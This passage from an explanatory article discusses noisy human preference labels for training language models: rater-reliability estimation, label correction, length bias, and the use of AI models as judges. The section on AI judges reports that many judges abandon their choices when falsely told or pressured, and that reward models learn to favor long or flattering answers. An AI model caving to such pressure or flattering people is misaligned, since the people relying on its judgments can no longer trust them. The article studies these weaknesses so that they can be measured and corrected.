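Unequal access to data made this worse. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) highlights the finding that Arena removed fewer proprietary models and included them in more comparisons, which gave their developers more votes to learn from. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, even limited extra Arena data could bring relative gains of up to 112% on a test drawn from similar prompts. A model trained on voters' preferences will learn their biases along with their reasonable wishes.

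### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the right answers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 47 pairs. Ana disagrees with the other two on 11, Ben on 21, and Cleo on 21. Ana therefore agrees with each of the others on 68 pairs, while Ben and Cleo agree with each other on 58.

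The method starts by treating the majority choice as correct. Ana is in the majority on 89 pairs, and Ben and Cleo on 79 each. It then weights each vote by the log odds that the rater is right, which gives Ana 2.09 and the others 1.33 each. When Ana is alone, the others outvote her by 2.65 to 2.09, so there is a 36% chance that she is right. The method therefore counts her as 0.36 correct on each of those 11 pairs, recalculates everyone's accuracy, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

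| Round | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Cleo's | Chance that Ana is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| Second | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| Third | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The method gives more weight to Ana's label than to the other two raters' labels combined. If each pair has one right answer that every attentive rater finds, her accuracy of 95% corresponds to an attention rate of 0.9, and the others' accuracy of 70% corresponds to 0.4.

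A hundred pairs are too few for a real decision. If Ben and Cleo had agreed on 64 pairs instead of 58, Ana's estimated accuracy would be 84%. In MultiPref, if the work was spread evenly, each of the 189 raters gave about 210 labels and shared only three or four pairs with any one colleague, so an estimate of one rater's accuracy has to combine comparisons with many colleagues.

The method fails when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Cleo usually pick the longer answer and so agree on 90 pairs, while Ana reads carefully and agrees with each of them on 60. The method then estimates that Ben and Cleo are each about 95% accurate and that Ana is 61% accurate. The same happens if Ben and Cleo copy the same chatbot. A rater with unusual but sincere tastes also looks unreliable, because the method assumes that one answer is right.

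Estimating rater reliability requires knowing who gave each label. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates labels and rater reliability together and reports that this trains better models. MultiPref includes rater identifiers, but HelpSteer2 doesn't, so for HelpSteer2 the researchers used a label's position in the list as a stand-in. The first label on one item may come from a different person than the first label on the next, and the researchers acknowledge that using position may add noise.

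### Correcting or discarding labels

If a client knows how often labels are wrong but not which ones, it can correct the training formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the version for DPO:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × L(as recorded) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

L is the usual training penalty for a pair, and ε is the chance that a label is reversed. At η = 0.7, ε is 0.15, so the recorded label gets a weight of 1.21 and the reversed label a weight of −0.21. On the pair where 71% of labels favored A, these weights restore the 80% that favored A among careful raters.

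The correction depends on an accurate estimate of ε. If the raters had been careful and 71% really preferred A, the same correction would produce 80% and overstate their preference. The textbook gives 0.05 to 0.2 as the range of ε that covers most real data, but other papers put the noise at up to 40%, partly because they count disagreement as error. Gold questions can help a client estimate ε for its own raters, but they won't reveal a bias the raters share, and a single value of ε can't represent one.

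Discarding doubtful pairs has had mixed results. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs on which a reward model was confident. This helped when errors were concentrated in close pairs, even though the best setting removed more than half the data, but it did not help when errors were random. They also measured confidence with the same model that defined the correct labels, and a real client doesn't have such a model.

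A client can instead reverse labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. *RLTHF* (2025) did this to 25% of Anthropic's early labels and 20% of a set of summary comparisons, and the models it trained on the new labels won more often. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also improved a reward model by reversing suspicious labels. But a model it trained on only the strongest preferences learned surface patterns.

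If the reward model already favors longer answers, the labels that conflict with its scores will include many from raters who correctly chose a short answer. Reversing those labels would strengthen the bias. Cleaning can also change whose opinion the data represents. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering raters flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels.

An experiment by Wu suggests that a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a rater chose an answer for the stated reason. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to compare answers and explain their choices, but for four of the 20 pairs, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants didn't object in 91% of these cases. One chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet. The experiment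 doesn't measure how many labels were wrong, since the original choices may have been sound.

### Keeping disagreement and removing length

A reward model can also predict the distribution of labels for an answer instead of a single score. For example, it might predict that 70% of raters will like a blunt reply and 30% will dislike it. The developer can then avoid answers that a large minority hates, or adapt the reply to the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier research in which models that kept individual raters' perspectives did better on subjective tasks than those using majority labels.

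However, careless labels can look like real disagreement, so the developer also needs to show raters some items more than once to distinguish those with a stable minority view from those who are guessing.

To correct for length, a client can include the style term from the Arena formula when training the reward model and omit it when scoring new answers. This requires only the answers' text. More general methods try to remove irrelevant traits without naming them in advance. Hahm and colleagues tested three such reward models on the word that went with better answers. With one, the word spread to every answer. With the other two, it appeared in about 60% and 67% of answers, but the language models trained with them also improved much less. When a trait almost always accompanies quality, a reward model has little basis for separating the two from labels alone.

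| Repair | Data needed | Availability in released datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Several labels per pair, rater identifiers | MultiPref has both; HelpSteer2 lacks identifiers |
| Corrected training formula | An error rate from gold questions or repeated items | PRISM has some repeats, but only by accident |
| Predicting disagreement | Separate labels, and repeated items to detect guessing | MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have separate labels |
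| Correcting for length | Full text of both answers | Common, including in Anthropic's early data |
| Checking for changes over time | Timestamps, rater identifiers | Timestamps often, identifiers less reliably, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk |

### AI judges

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or other AI models could avoid raters' biases. An AI judge doesn't get tired, costs little and can apply the same written rule to every pair. But developers usually train the underlying model partly on human preferences, so it may have learned from them to favor long or flattering answers. The judges in the multilingual test described earlier favored long answers and whichever answer came first.

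Using one model as the judge also removes the protection of asking different people. If the model wrongly favors confident answers, that bias will apply to all 100,000 pairs. Adding more judges helps only if their mistakes differ, and they may not, because companies often train their models on similar data.

Wu had 15 AI judges, most of them small or now outdated, choose between answers, and then replied to each choice. When the reply calmly but falsely said they had chosen the other answer, nine judges almost always corrected it. When the reply urged them to reconsider, the typical judge switched about 91% of the time. This is a serious weakness in a conversation, but a client can largely avoid it by showing the judge each pair separately and taking its first answer.

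*Checking the Checkers* cites experiments in which training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a language model worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. Those thresholds come from tasks with verifiable answers. For questions of taste, accuracy can't be measured until the client decides whose preferences count.

A client can test a model judge more thoroughly than it can test a human rater. It can show the judge the same pair a hundred times, varying the order, length and tone to see which changes alter its choice. The client still has to ask users whether the judge's choices match what they want.
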